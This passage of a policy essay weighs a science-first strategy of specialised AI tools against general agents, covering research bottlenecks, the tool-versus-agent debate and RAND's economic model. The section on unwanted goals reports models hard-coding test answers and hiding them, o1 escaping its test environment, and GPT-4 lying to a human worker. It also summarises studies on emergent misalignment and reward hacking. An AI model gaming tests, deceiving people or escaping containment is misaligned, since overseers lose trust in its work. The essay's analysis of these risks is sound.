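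Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have come out since. But the results fit with those of Chen and colleagues, whose agents beat human researchers at fixing known alignment failures. Those agents had a score to improve, whereas the NeurIPS questions required agents to decide what would count as a good answer.

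AlphaFold could not have attempted either task, so the fair comparison for a science-first plan is between general agents and human scientists with specialised tools. On open-ended questions, the scientists still seem to have an important advantage because they can recognise a bad research design and start again.

### A virtual biologist, or more data?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could eventually take over the scientist's role as well. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, describes AI as a "virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do". He predicts that powerful AI could make discoveries at least ten times as fast, delivering the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists the results Amodei expects, including the prevention or treatment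 of nearly all infectious diseases and the elimination of most cancers.

Amodei's main evidence is that a very small number of researchers make a large share of the great discoveries, often several each. That suggests discovery depends more on skill than luck, so adding many highly skilled researchers should lead to more discoveries. Lockwood, who published notes on Amodei's essay, finds this argument compelling. He also shares Amodei's doubt that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year.

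Specialised systems cannot supply this kind of skill. If Amodei is right that it is the scarce resource, a science-first plan based on AlphaFold-like systems would give up most of the benefit.

Javorsky argues instead that the scarce resource is data. Her 2026 essay, *AI vs Cancer*, argues that AI solves problems from either first principles or data. Mathematics and physics have known rules that an AI can reason from. Biology has no comparable set of rules, she says in an interview, so an AI has to learn from measurements, and the measurements that matter most for cancer are often missing. The Future of Life Institute's summary of her case, *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, also lists bad incentives as an obstacle.

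She also argues that medicine already has more scientists than it has the laboratory space and money to support. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now takes 73 days, yet the number of new approved treatments has stayed roughly flat. This is suggestive, but the number of papers published is a poor measure of intelligence. One very good idea may be worth more than a thousand average studies, and Amodei hopes AI will provide such ideas.

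Her comparison of budgets has a similar weakness. She contrasts more than $540 billion of spending on advanced AI and its infrastructure in 2026 with $7.2 billion for the National Cancer Institute, the main American public funder of cancer research. The AI figure covers data centres that will serve all kinds of customers, while the cancer figure leaves out drug companies and other countries. The gap shows where investors are putting their money, but not how much progress cancer research would make if they moved it there.

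Transformer explains why the data is missing. A biopsy shows a tumour at one moment, and measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers cannot watch the same cells evolve. Tumours grown in a dish behave differently from those in a body. Old laboratory records are often too messy to use. Robots could run more experiments, but they still struggle with delicate work such as handling newborn mice.

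A simple calculation shows why these delays matter. Let *p* be the share of a research programme that consists of thinking and computing, and let AI do that share *s* times as fast. The whole programme then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a hypothetical drug takes twelve years to develop, four of them for thinking and eight for experiments and trials. An AI that thinks ten times as fast cuts the total to 8.4 years, a speed-up of about 1.4. Even if the AI thought instantly, the experiments and trials would still take eight years, so the speed-up would be only 1.5. To get the tenfold speed-up Amodei predicts, AI would have to shorten the experiments and trials as well.

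Amodei acknowledges these limits in his essay, which lists the speed of the outside world, the need for data and the complexity of living things among the factors that constrain even very intelligent AI. He expects the virtual biologist to partly overcome them by designing better experiments and choosing better drugs, and he has called for regulators to approve highly effective drugs faster. Transformer cites an objection from Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development, that even if a drug is more likely to work, proving that it works takes just as long. If a trial measures how many patients are alive after five years, the researchers have to wait five years.

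Choosing better drug candidates would still produce more drugs, even if each one took as long as before. If AI raised the share of drugs that get through all three phases of clinical trials from 6% to 24%, the same number of trials would yield four times as many treatments. Patients would see no change for years and then a large improvement. So Amodei's forecast seems too optimistic about how soon the first cures would arrive, but Javorsky's argument does not rule out big gains later.

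In 2026 Amodei himself conceded that AI companies, including his own, have yet to deliver on their big promises to benefit the world.

### What the missing data mean for science first

Javorsky's argument helps the case for the science-first strategy. If data and trials are the main bottleneck, delaying general AI by several years would postpone fewer cures than its supporters fear. Some patients might accept that delay. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley who has about a one in four chance of breast cancer because of a genetic mutation, wrote that she would wait longer for a cure if it meant approaching AI more carefully.

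But by the same argument, specialised systems are limited too. They depend on curated data even more than general models do, since a general model can at least bring in knowledge from other fields. Transformer points out that a perfect AlphaFold, with the structure of every protein, would bring biologists little closer to understanding why cancer spreads. Developers can't train an equivalent of AlphaFold for that problem until somebody has collected an equivalent of the Protein Data Bank.

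A plan that relied only on building more specialised models could therefore produce many good predictions but few cures. Some investors have already concluded this. Jory Bell of the investment firm Playground Global told Transformer that he favours companies with a new way of producing data that nobody has yet collected. Producing such data requires laboratories and patients as well as software, and would be useful whichever kind of AI came first.

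### General models that use specialised tools

Developers are combining specialised and general systems. Isomorphic Labs' announcement of November 2026 describes specialised simulation models that work with the company's own AI agents, which reason about complex biological systems. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts combine ideas from a model with checks in Lean. The two kinds of system complement each other because the general model suggests what to try and the specialised tool gives a more reliable answer.

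This hybrid weakens the case for building only specialised systems, because a team that did without a general model would have to do all the connecting work by hand. It also complicates any attempt to use funding to change the order of development. A better protein model is as useful to a general agent that can call it as it is to a biologist. Funders who paid for specialised tools could therefore make general agents more valuable and give companies another reason to build them.

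Companies now build hybrid systems by adding scientific tools to general models they already have, so the hybrid approach favours developing general models first. A rule against general models would exclude many of the newest research products, while merely encouraging specialised systems would leave that order unchanged.

A science-first version is still possible if people control the connection, as in the drug programme that would fit both Aguirre's and Drexler's schemes. This would be slower than letting an agent run the whole search, and it might be less effective if acting on the world makes a system better at reasoning about it. The delay may be modest in drug development, since a biologist can approve a list of molecules in an afternoon and the trials that follow take years. In mathematics and computer science, where an agent can test an idea in seconds, waiting for a person would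 slow the research much more.

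## Would research systems become general agents anyway?

Some research systems would become general agents, mainly because people would deliberately turn them into agents. A broad model that answers scientific questions becomes an agent once somebody adds software that carries out its answers, but a system that only predicts protein structures has almost no way of becoming one.

People who expect tools to turn into agents give three reasons. One is that people will add agency to a tool because waiting for human approval is slow. Another is that ruling out agency makes a system worse at science. The most worrying is that training on hard problems may produce goal-directed behaviour that nobody asked for. A law or a company policy could stop people from adding agency, but would do little about goals that arise in training unless it also restricted the training.

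### When people add the agency

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for AI tools in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can change the settings or ignore the advice.

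According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but the tool then explains the result to the user, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate calculating from acting in almost all modern software, so he expected general AI to work as a tool by default. He also saw no reason for a tool to trick its user, because its instructions don't include bringing about a high score.

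But if programmers can separate the steps that easily, they can also rejoin them. The writer Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they would, because agents are faster and do more of what people want. For example, a driver wants directions only as a means of arriving.

Gwern's point about speed rests on Amdahl's law, under which the slowest remaining step limits how much a process can speed up. Here that step is human approval, while in the earlier calculation for drug development it was experiments and trials. If approval takes 20% of a research cycle, AI can speed up the cycle at most 5-fold, however fast it makes everything else. Cutting approval to 5% raises the limit to 20-fold.

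| Speed of everything except approval | Overall gain if approval took 20% of the cycle | Overall gain if approval took 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 100 times as fast | 4.8 | 16.8 |
| Instant | 5 | 20 |

The temptation to remove human approval grows as the AI improves. If approval takes 20% of the research cycle today, removing it would make the cycle only 1.25 times as fast. If everything else became 100 times as fast, approval would take up 96% of the cycle, and removing it would make the cycle 26 times as fast.

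This assumes that everything except approval can speed up, which is often false in a laboratory. Suppose approval takes 20% of a cycle, thinking 20%, and waiting for cells to grow 60%. Even if thinking became instant, removing the approver would make the remaining cycle only a third faster. The pressure to remove the approver is much stronger in mathematics, software and quick AI experiments, and AI research is the field where supporters of science first most want people to stay in charge.

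A team can also spend less time on approvals without dropping them. It might approve a week's plan at once, or let software pass routine experiments and send only unusual ones to a person. Each hour of human attention then covers more experiments. Gwern describes signs of a similar weakening of human control in the American drone programme, where the Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots and the remaining control risked becoming a formality.

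The approver may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess has a clear winner, so players could see when the human had become a burden. It is seldom possible to tell so quickly in research. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all their own engineering and still chose poor research designs, so human approval probably still improves research plans, even if line-by-line approval doesn't improve code.

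The forum post *Tools want to become agents* argues that a planning tool might recommend turning itself into an agent. If a user asks for the best way to reach a goal with the available resources, the tool is one of those resources, so a good plan may be to put it in charge. One commenter objected that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would not do this. The reply was that the tool could stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan could still turn it into an agent. The planner would have to be broad enough to consider itself part of the world, and somebody would have to accept the plan. Another commenter raised the more ordinary danger that people add a little autonomy at a time because each addition seems like a good idea.

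In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion held eleven years after Karnofsky's critique, one participant credited him with partly foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern was winning, because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. The growth of autonomous agents since then supports that judgement, although general models did first arrive as tools, as Karnofsky expected.

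### Does acting make a system better at science?

Gwern also argues that tools will be worse than agents at thinking. A system that learns has to choose which data to study, how long to work on a hard question and which experiment would teach it most. He counts these choices as actions, so he expects that a system that can make them will learn more from the same resources.

Adaptive experimental design, which uses each result to help choose the next experiment, can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose a chemist has 1,000 doses of a drug and wants to find the lowest one that kills a cell culture, knowing that every higher dose will also kill it. A fixed plan that covers every dose takes 1,000 tests. An adaptive plan starts in the middle. If dose 500 kills the cells, the answer is 500 or lower, so the chemist tests dose 250 next. Each test halves the remaining range, so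 ten tests are enough.

Real measurements are noisy and real questions are less tidy, so the savings are usually much smaller. Gwern mentions gains of 50% or more over designs that divide the sample evenly. He also points to clinical trials that can stop early once the answer is clear.

His best example from AI is AlphaGo. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves in a fixed collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it reach positions that no human game contained.

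Gwern also argues that an agent can never be worse than a tool, because it can always choose not to act and work like a tool instead. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting is useless. The argument also considers only performance, not the harm an agent might do while it learns.

These arguments show that a research system needs feedback, but a person can provide it. In the dose example, a tool could name each dose and the chemist could run the test. If every test took a day, ten approvals would add almost no time. Bengio's Scientist AI would work like this, proposing informative experiments for people to carry out. Gwern also defines actions very broadly. His definition includes attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to certain parts of its input. Every transformer uses attention, including those behind chatbots that only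 answer questions.

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak instead thinks a language model can add intelligence to a person or another AI, much as a forklift with no plans of its own adds strength to its driver. He observed that developers used the vast majority of a GPT model's computing power for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a fixed collection. Most of the model's intelligence would then come from prediction, and agency would be a small addition. He did not claim that this made agents safe or unlikely. One participant in the *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* discussion was surprised that models had become so general with so little agency, which fits Barak's view.

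OpenAI scaled up pretraining a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Developers have made little progress in scaling it further. Since 2024, they have instead used much more reinforcement learning to train models to reason through problems.

The training that follows pretraining is using more computing power. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much computing power as pretraining. It also reports that OpenAI increased the computing power for this stage more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4. For the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025),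 pretraining still took most of the processor time, but the later stages took a substantial share.

The share of computing power used in a training stage doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from that stage. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where they could control all the training data and check every move. They pretrained small networks on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a network only if it got every move of the solution right.

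Pretraining on prediction was necessary. Networks with little of it gained little from reinforcement learning, and those with more improved faster. But as the total training budget grew, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for one size of network. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened good moves that the network already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised correct moves from a probability below 5% into the network's top three choices. It also strengthened some wrong moves.

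A small test in mathematics showed the same link between pretraining and later gains. These networks were tiny by commercial standards, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* similarly argues that reinforcement learning lets larger models do some tasks they could not do before, however long they worked on an answer. It also warns that there is little data on how these gains scale.

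Barak's claim is therefore more accurate for the pretrained model than for the finished system. Learning to predict static data still makes the later training possible, but reward-based training now appears to add new abilities as well as making existing ones easier to use.

That training does not require a system to act in the world. The chess networks learned by solving puzzles with known answers, and language models can learn from mathematics problems in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies reward-based training to ordinary collections of text, without human labelling. A developer who wants a strong scientific tool can train it in a sealed computer and still get some of the benefits Gwern describes. The disadvantage is that this trains the system to pursue rewards.

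### Goals that nobody asked for

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, and Nate Soares think this disadvantage is decisive. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AI systems become more "driven" as developers train them to be more effective. Developers reward success rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line, so they keep whatever produces success, including habits they never wanted.

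Hard problems usually take many steps, and some attempts fail. A system is more likely to solve them if it keeps trying and removes obstacles or finds unexpected ways around them. Training that rewards solutions will strengthen those habits. If the habits are general enough, the system may also use them against obstacles that people put there on purpose, such as restrictions or tests.

Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of writing a working program, and some users reported that it hid these shortcuts in other files. OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. GPT-4 falsely claimed to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA.

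In each of these cases, somebody had given a general model a task and some means to act. The cases therefore show that capable models can pursue a task in ways their developers did not want, but not that training alone turns a tool into an agent. The cheating by Chen and colleagues' automated researchers has the same limitation.

Controlled experiments give better evidence that training on a narrow technical task can change behaviour elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. In conversations unrelated to programming, some of the models then gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the models seem to have learned something about intentions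 as well as code.

That study trained models to imitate harmful examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the process that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training. The model learned to cheat. It also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, although nobody had rewarded it for either. Several remedies worked, including preventing the cheating and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting.

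Useful skills can also transfer between fields. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* cites several studies in which models trained by reward did better on unfamiliar problems than models trained on examples. A developer who trains a general model heavily on chemistry may therefore also improve its planning in other fields.

In both experiments on misconduct, the models had already learned a great deal about people, deception and computers before the narrow training began. A specialised system has much less knowledge for the training to draw on. The chess networks of Shen and colleagues had a vocabulary of only 81 symbols, for things like pieces, squares and special moves. Reinforcement learning made them better at chess and reinforced some of their mistakes, but they could not describe a user, a test or an off switch. The evidence supports Yudkowsky and Soares for broad models trained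 by reward, but gives little reason to expect the same from narrow ones.

### Which research systems are exposed

The following table compares a protein-structure model such as AlphaFold, a broad predictor that only answers questions, and a laboratory agent that reads papers, writes code and orders experiments.

| | Could people easily make it a general agent? | Would acting improve its science? | Could training give it unwanted goals? |
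|---|---|---|---|
| **Protein-structure model** | No. Added software would only automate protein predictions | A little, by choosing which proteins to measure next | Very unlikely, since it knows about little except proteins |
| **Question-answering predictor** | Yes. Added software can carry out its answers | Yes, but people can run the experiments it suggests | Less likely if it learns only to predict, more likely if it also learns from rewards |
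| **Laboratory agent** | It is already close to being one | Yes, especially when experiments are quick | Yes, if developers reward it for finishing long tasks |

The laboratory agent needs the most attention because its abilities are much broader than its job. Reading, programming and placing orders are useful in almost any office, so its permissions may be the only thing keeping it in the laboratory. In that case, someone could switch it from a freezer inventory to a company's accounts without retraining it, and by Aguirre's test it would be a general system even before the switch.

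Bengio's safeguards against hidden goals would not stop somebody with a copy of the question-answering predictor from connecting it to other software and repeatedly asking which action would work best. By contrast, a protein-structure model does not become an agent even when a general agent uses it as a tool.

### What the limits would cost

Developers could restrict a research system by withholding tools, training it only on data from one field, or avoiding reinforcement learning. Each restriction prevents different problems.

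| Limit | What it would prevent | What could still go wrong | Likely cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No access to tools** | The system acting without a person | Somebody with a copy adds the tools | Small if experiments take weeks, large in mathematics and software |
| **Data from one field only** | Most ways of becoming a general agent | People misuse it within its field | Small for protein structure, large for questions that cross fields |
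| **No reinforcement learning** | Habits that come from chasing rewards | People add software, or the model imitates somebody with goals | Large where a computer can check the answers, small for protein structure |

Withholding tools is the easiest limit to apply and to undo. Without tools, a system can't test and revise its ideas as Chen's automated researchers did. A person has to carry each suggestion to the computer or laboratory and bring back the result, and Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much this slows the research. A developer could soften the limit by letting the system run code in a sealed computer but not reach the internet or place orders. This would keep most of the benefit in mathematics, though a capable system might look for weaknesses in the seal, as o1 did in its test.

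Training on one field gives the strongest protection, since a system that knows only chemistry cannot run a business or write a persuasive email. How much this limits the system's ability in that field depends on how much the field draws on others. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) showed with an artificial task that training can be too narrow. Networks had to say whether the number of ones at 16 hidden positions in a string of digits was odd or even, a problem that splits into four easier ones with four positions each. When networks trained on the easier problems as well as the hard one, 27 out of 40 learned the hard one, but none of the 40 trained only on the hard problem learned it, even after two billion examples.

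Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and note that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a large body of text. The easy problems were also closely related to the hard one. The result suggests that a chemistry system needs to learn a lot of basic chemistry, but it does not show that the system needs to learn history or cooking.

Developers might instead start with a general model and remove unwanted skills. Michaud and colleagues found that skills often overlap inside a network. After they removed as much as they could while keeping one skill, a little extra training often brought back part of another. Removal was more reliable when they added a training step that concentrated the wanted skill in fewer parts of the network. Without such a step, users of a published model might be able to restore the removed skills.

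Avoiding reinforcement learning would not stop people from building agents, because they were already doing so with earlier models. It also would not remove all goal-directed behaviour, since a model trained only to predict text can still imitate people with goals, as Gwern saw GPT-3 do. It would hinder research most in mathematics and programming, where reward-based training works well because a computer can check the answers. It would have almost no effect on protein-structure models, which learn from measured structures.

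Developers do not need to apply all three limits at once. A program could have agency, and even use reinforcement learning, while modelling only doses and cell cultures. It could choose each test, instruct a robot and learn from the result without waiting for a person. This design keeps the full advantage of adaptive experiments at machine speed. People would still read the literature and decide which experiment is worth automating, perhaps with help from a broad question-answering model.

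## Would companies choose it when customers want general assistants?

Most companies would not put science first for commercial reasons alone. Investors put billions of dollars into AI for science, but a developer can sell a general assistant to almost anyone as soon as it works, while a company that searches for drugs may wait a decade for its first sale. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft have argued publicly for specialised systems, but both have also built or promised general assistants.

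### Why an assistant earns sooner than a discovery

A developer can train a general model once and sell it to lawyers, programmers, students and hospitals. A specialised research system has far fewer possible customers. About 3 million researchers use AlphaFold, and Hassabis thinks they include almost every biologist in the world. If each paid $1,000 a year, AlphaFold would earn $3 billion a year. That would be a good business, but it is only 0.003% of the roughly $100 trillion world economy. Aguirre thinks AI companies are aiming at the large share of that economy that is spent on labour.

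DeepMind gave AlphaFold's predictions away. In a Stanford interview published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis said that the database would have been hugely valuable as private property, but that one organisation could have explored only a small fraction of its uses. He also thought it right to give something back, because DeepMind had trained AlphaFold on public data. Google's executives agreed, and he doubts that every company would have. AlphaFold is good evidence that a specialised system can be valuable to science, but it provides little evidence about whether a company could survive on the income from one.

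A company could instead keep its discoveries and sell drugs, but it would have to wait. Hassabis told Abram, in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO* (2026), that a drug takes about ten years to develop and that only about 10% get through all the clinical stages. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year. For every dollar spent at the start, a successful product must then bring in

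(1.10)^*t* / *p* dollars,

where *t* is the number of years before the company gets paid and *p* is the chance of success. The last row of the table is an invented assistant for comparison.

| | Years until payment | Chance of success | Needed from a success, per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug at present | 10 | 10% | $26 |
| Drug, if AI doubles the chance of success | 10 | 20% | $13 |
| Drug, if AI also saves two years | 8 | 20% | $11 |
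| General assistant | 1 | 50% | $2.20 |

Real companies spread their spending over the whole period, and they can sell a stake in a promising drug to a larger firm before the trials end. But the table still shows why better drug candidates would help such a company more than getting candidates sooner. Doubling the chance of success halves what each successful drug has to earn, while saving two years cuts it by less than a fifth.

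General assistants also improve through use. Hassabis told Abram that developers cannot fully understand their systems until millions of people have tried them, and that the public now gets AI only three to six months after the laboratories do. A drug company cannot learn this way, because it has to show that a drug is reasonably safe before many people take it.

Some investors are willing to wait for returns. Isomorphic Labs raised or announced $7.1 billion in 2026, about 1.3% of the $540 billion or more that Javorsky gives for that year's spending on advanced AI and its infrastructure. The comparison is rough, since Isomorphic is only one company and some of that infrastructure serves scientists. More importantly, developers of general models already have paying customers, while Isomorphic still depends on its investors' patience.

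### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

The commercial pull towards agents partly reflects how much they could add to the economy. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI agents do any job at least as well as a person and can copy themselves. Sytsma simulated both worlds from 2025 to 2045, running the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

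In Tool World, yearly output *Y* depends on physical capital *K* (such as machines and buildings), technology *A* and the number of human workers *L*:

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65.

In Agent World, *N* agents join the workforce, and each does the work of *w* people:

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*L* + *w* × *N*))^0.65.

Suppose an economy with 100 workers adds 50 agents that each do the work of two people. The effective workforce doubles, so output rises by about 57% even with the same machines and technology.

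The human workforce in the model grows by only 0.5% to 0.7% a year. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware society buys, and the hardware gets 15% cheaper each year until it reaches a minimum price. From some year between 2026 and 2030, the model also lets the number of agents grow faster than the stock of hardware, to represent agents that help build more agents.

Technology improves through research, and new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, a researcher with AI counts as 1.1 to 1.9 researchers. In Agent World, agents do research themselves, and each counts as 1 to 20 human researchers.

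| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median gap of 2.6 points. By 2045, its output is on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth raise that average considerably. If each world grew at its median rate, 4.6% for Agent World and 2.0% for Tool World, Agent World's output would be about 1.7 times as large after 20 years, which is still an enormous gain.

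Tool World comes out slightly ahead in about 2% of the runs, when computing power is scarce and agents are inefficient. The equations for Agent World leave out the boost that tools give to human researchers. For example, if AI tools make 100 researchers 50% more productive, Tool World has the equivalent of 150 researchers. If Agent World has the same 100 people and ten agents, each worth two researchers, it has the equivalent of 120. In practice, people would keep their tools when agents arrived, so these runs give little reason to think that a company could earn more by avoiding agents.

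### How much the assumptions decide

Sytsma finds it unsurprising that Agent World usually wins, because he defined Tool World as an economy limited by the size of its population. The equations also restrict Tool World by having AI tools directly raise only researchers' productivity, so a tool that lets a nurse see more patients would not raise output. Tool World is therefore close to a world where AI speeds up science and little else, and in the model it gets only 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year.

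A research programme consists of many tasks, so it can speed up much less than a single task does. This limits how much supporters of science first could infer from AlphaFold, which made one research task far more than 1.9 times as fast. In the earlier example of a twelve-year drug programme, thinking ten times as fast sped up the whole programme by a factor of only 1.4, which is within Sytsma's range. His estimate would be too low if better tools also let researchers choose much better questions, or if ordinary workers benefited from them.

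The model makes generous assumptions about Agent World. It assumes that agents are at least as productive as the average worker, although Sytsma notes that existing systems may be less productive. It also assumes that an agent can replace a person completely. He cites studies suggesting that today's AI mostly complements human workers, and if that remains true of agents, people will be a bottleneck in Agent World too. The result depends most on how many agents a given amount of hardware can support. Sytsma had no direct evidence for this number, so he let it vary by a factor of 1,000.

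Most proposals for putting science first lie somewhere between Sytsma's two worlds. A laboratory robot that acts alone on a narrow range of tasks, for example, is more than an assistant but does not replace every worker. Sytsma finds only small gains in runs where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers. Where they make up at least 90%, annual growth by 2045 is more than 15 percentage points higher than in Tool World. But agents come to dominate research in the runs where they are cheap and productive, so the comparison does not show that partial automation has little value, or that a country could get explosive growth just by handing more of its research to agents.

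### What if the agents are not safe?

The model assumes that developers have solved alignment, so agents reliably do what people want. It also leaves out mass unemployment, political resistance and catastrophes. Sytsma acknowledges all this and describes his figures as the benefit side of a cost-benefit comparison.

Sytsma then estimates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's output at the 2025 level to make up for its slower growth, depending on how much society dislikes risk. That is surprisingly small compared with an economy 3.6 times as large. The two worlds take 10 to 15 years to diverge in most runs, and he discounts future output by 8% a year, so the extra output of the early 2040s counts for much less than output today.

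A small addition to his calculation shows how much depends on alignment. For the planner in his model who minds risk least, the value of an outcome rises with the square root of output, and Tool World needs 23% more output to draw level. Now suppose agents have a probability *p* of destroying the whole economy at the start. The two worlds are equally good when

(1 − *p*)² × 1.23 = 1,

which gives a *p* of about 10%. More cautious planners would accept less risk. The calculation counts only output up to 2045 and puts no separate value on human lives, but it also leaves out any growth after that date. If the many machine-learning researchers who put the risk of catastrophe above 10% are right, the economic case for agents disappears even in a model that is otherwise favourable to them.

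Sytsma also estimates how much output a delay would lose. If agents could begin multiplying one year earlier, the median benefit would be about 60% of a year's output, or roughly 5% for each month. At that rate, a two-year delay would use up the 1.2 years of output that the most cautious planner needs from safety. Hassabis's extra decade or two would lose far more. A delay that long would make sense only if it prevented a serious danger, not as a general precaution.

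A company can collect some of the extra output that its agents produce, but it would pay only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe. Companies will therefore choose agents in some cases where Sytsma's planner, who weighs costs and benefits for the whole of society, would not. Aguirre proposes strict liability, which would make developers pay for more of the harm, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the economy.

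### Is most of the value in research?

Leaders of AI companies often defend general AI by pointing to what it could do for research. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of which involve research in biology, neuroscience or economics. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute this emphasis in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They expect AI to create most of its economic value by automating ordinary jobs across the economy.

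As historical evidence, they attribute only about 20% of past growth in labour productivity to research and development, according to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a summary and critique on the Effective Altruism Forum. Technology can still matter on this view, but a new battery, for example, raises output only after people have built factories, trained staff and persuaded customers to buy it, and most of that work happens outside research departments.

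That 20% may be a poor guide to the future, because it reflects how much research people could afford to do. If AI cut research to a tenth of its cost, research's share of growth might rise. But if AI accelerated only research, people would still have to do most of the building and selling, which is also why Sytsma's Tool World grows so slowly.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, a company that works only on science gives up most of the market even if the science succeeds. It may not collect the full value of its discoveries either, as AlphaFold shows. Science compares better when judged by its value to society. Someone cured of cancer gains years of life worth far more to them than the price of the drug, and the difference isn't included in a company's revenue or in national output. Medical research can therefore be a better use of AI than it appears from sales alone, but companies will still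 do too little of it.

### How demand changed Hassabis's plan

Hassabis told the *Guardian* in the summer of 2025, before his interview with Abram, that he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold. Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis Thinks the AI Revolution Will Be 10x Bigger and Faster* (2025) reproduces the passage, and Crouse's *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (2025) covered the *Guardian* interview that August. Abram read the remark back to him in April 2026 and asked what the industry had gained and lost by taking the other path.

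His answer shows that his specialised systems would have relied on general AI research, not replaced it. Each would have done one job, using general algorithms that DeepMind was developing on the way to AGI.

Such a plan needs funding. DeepMind started with a couple of million dollars, and its founders took no salary. Hassabis recalled at Stanford that the money was running out while their program still could not win a single point at the video game Pong. Abram says Hassabis later sold the company to Google because Google promised to let it concentrate on scientific research. The sale gave DeepMind time to build AlphaFold without having to sell products, but it also meant that DeepMind's priorities could change with Google's, as they did after ChatGPT.

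Hassabis says the demand for chatbots surprised the whole industry. Developers knew their models' flaws so well that they did not expect the public to find the models useful, but people were happy to use them for summaries and brainstorming even though the models made things up. By his account, OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as something of a research experiment and did not expect it to spread so fast. So the leading laboratories found out what customers wanted when one of them released a product, and had not weighed assistants against science and chosen assistants before then.

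He told Abram that the commercial route had benefits too: progress is faster, ordinary people can try AI nearly as good as anything in the laboratories, and society can adjust in small steps instead of meeting AGI all at once. These are real arguments against keeping AI in the laboratory. The last is about safety, because a decade of secret or semi-secret development might give scientists more time to understand AI while leaving everyone else less prepared for it.

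Hassabis gave this account after the event, when he had good reason to present Google as a reluctant participant in the race, so his decisions are stronger evidence than his regrets. He took charge of Google's general products when Google had to compete, and DeepMind kept building specialised systems such as GenCast and AlphaGenome. The scientific work continued, but commercial pressure ended any chance that Google would hold back general AI until that work had succeeded.

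### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

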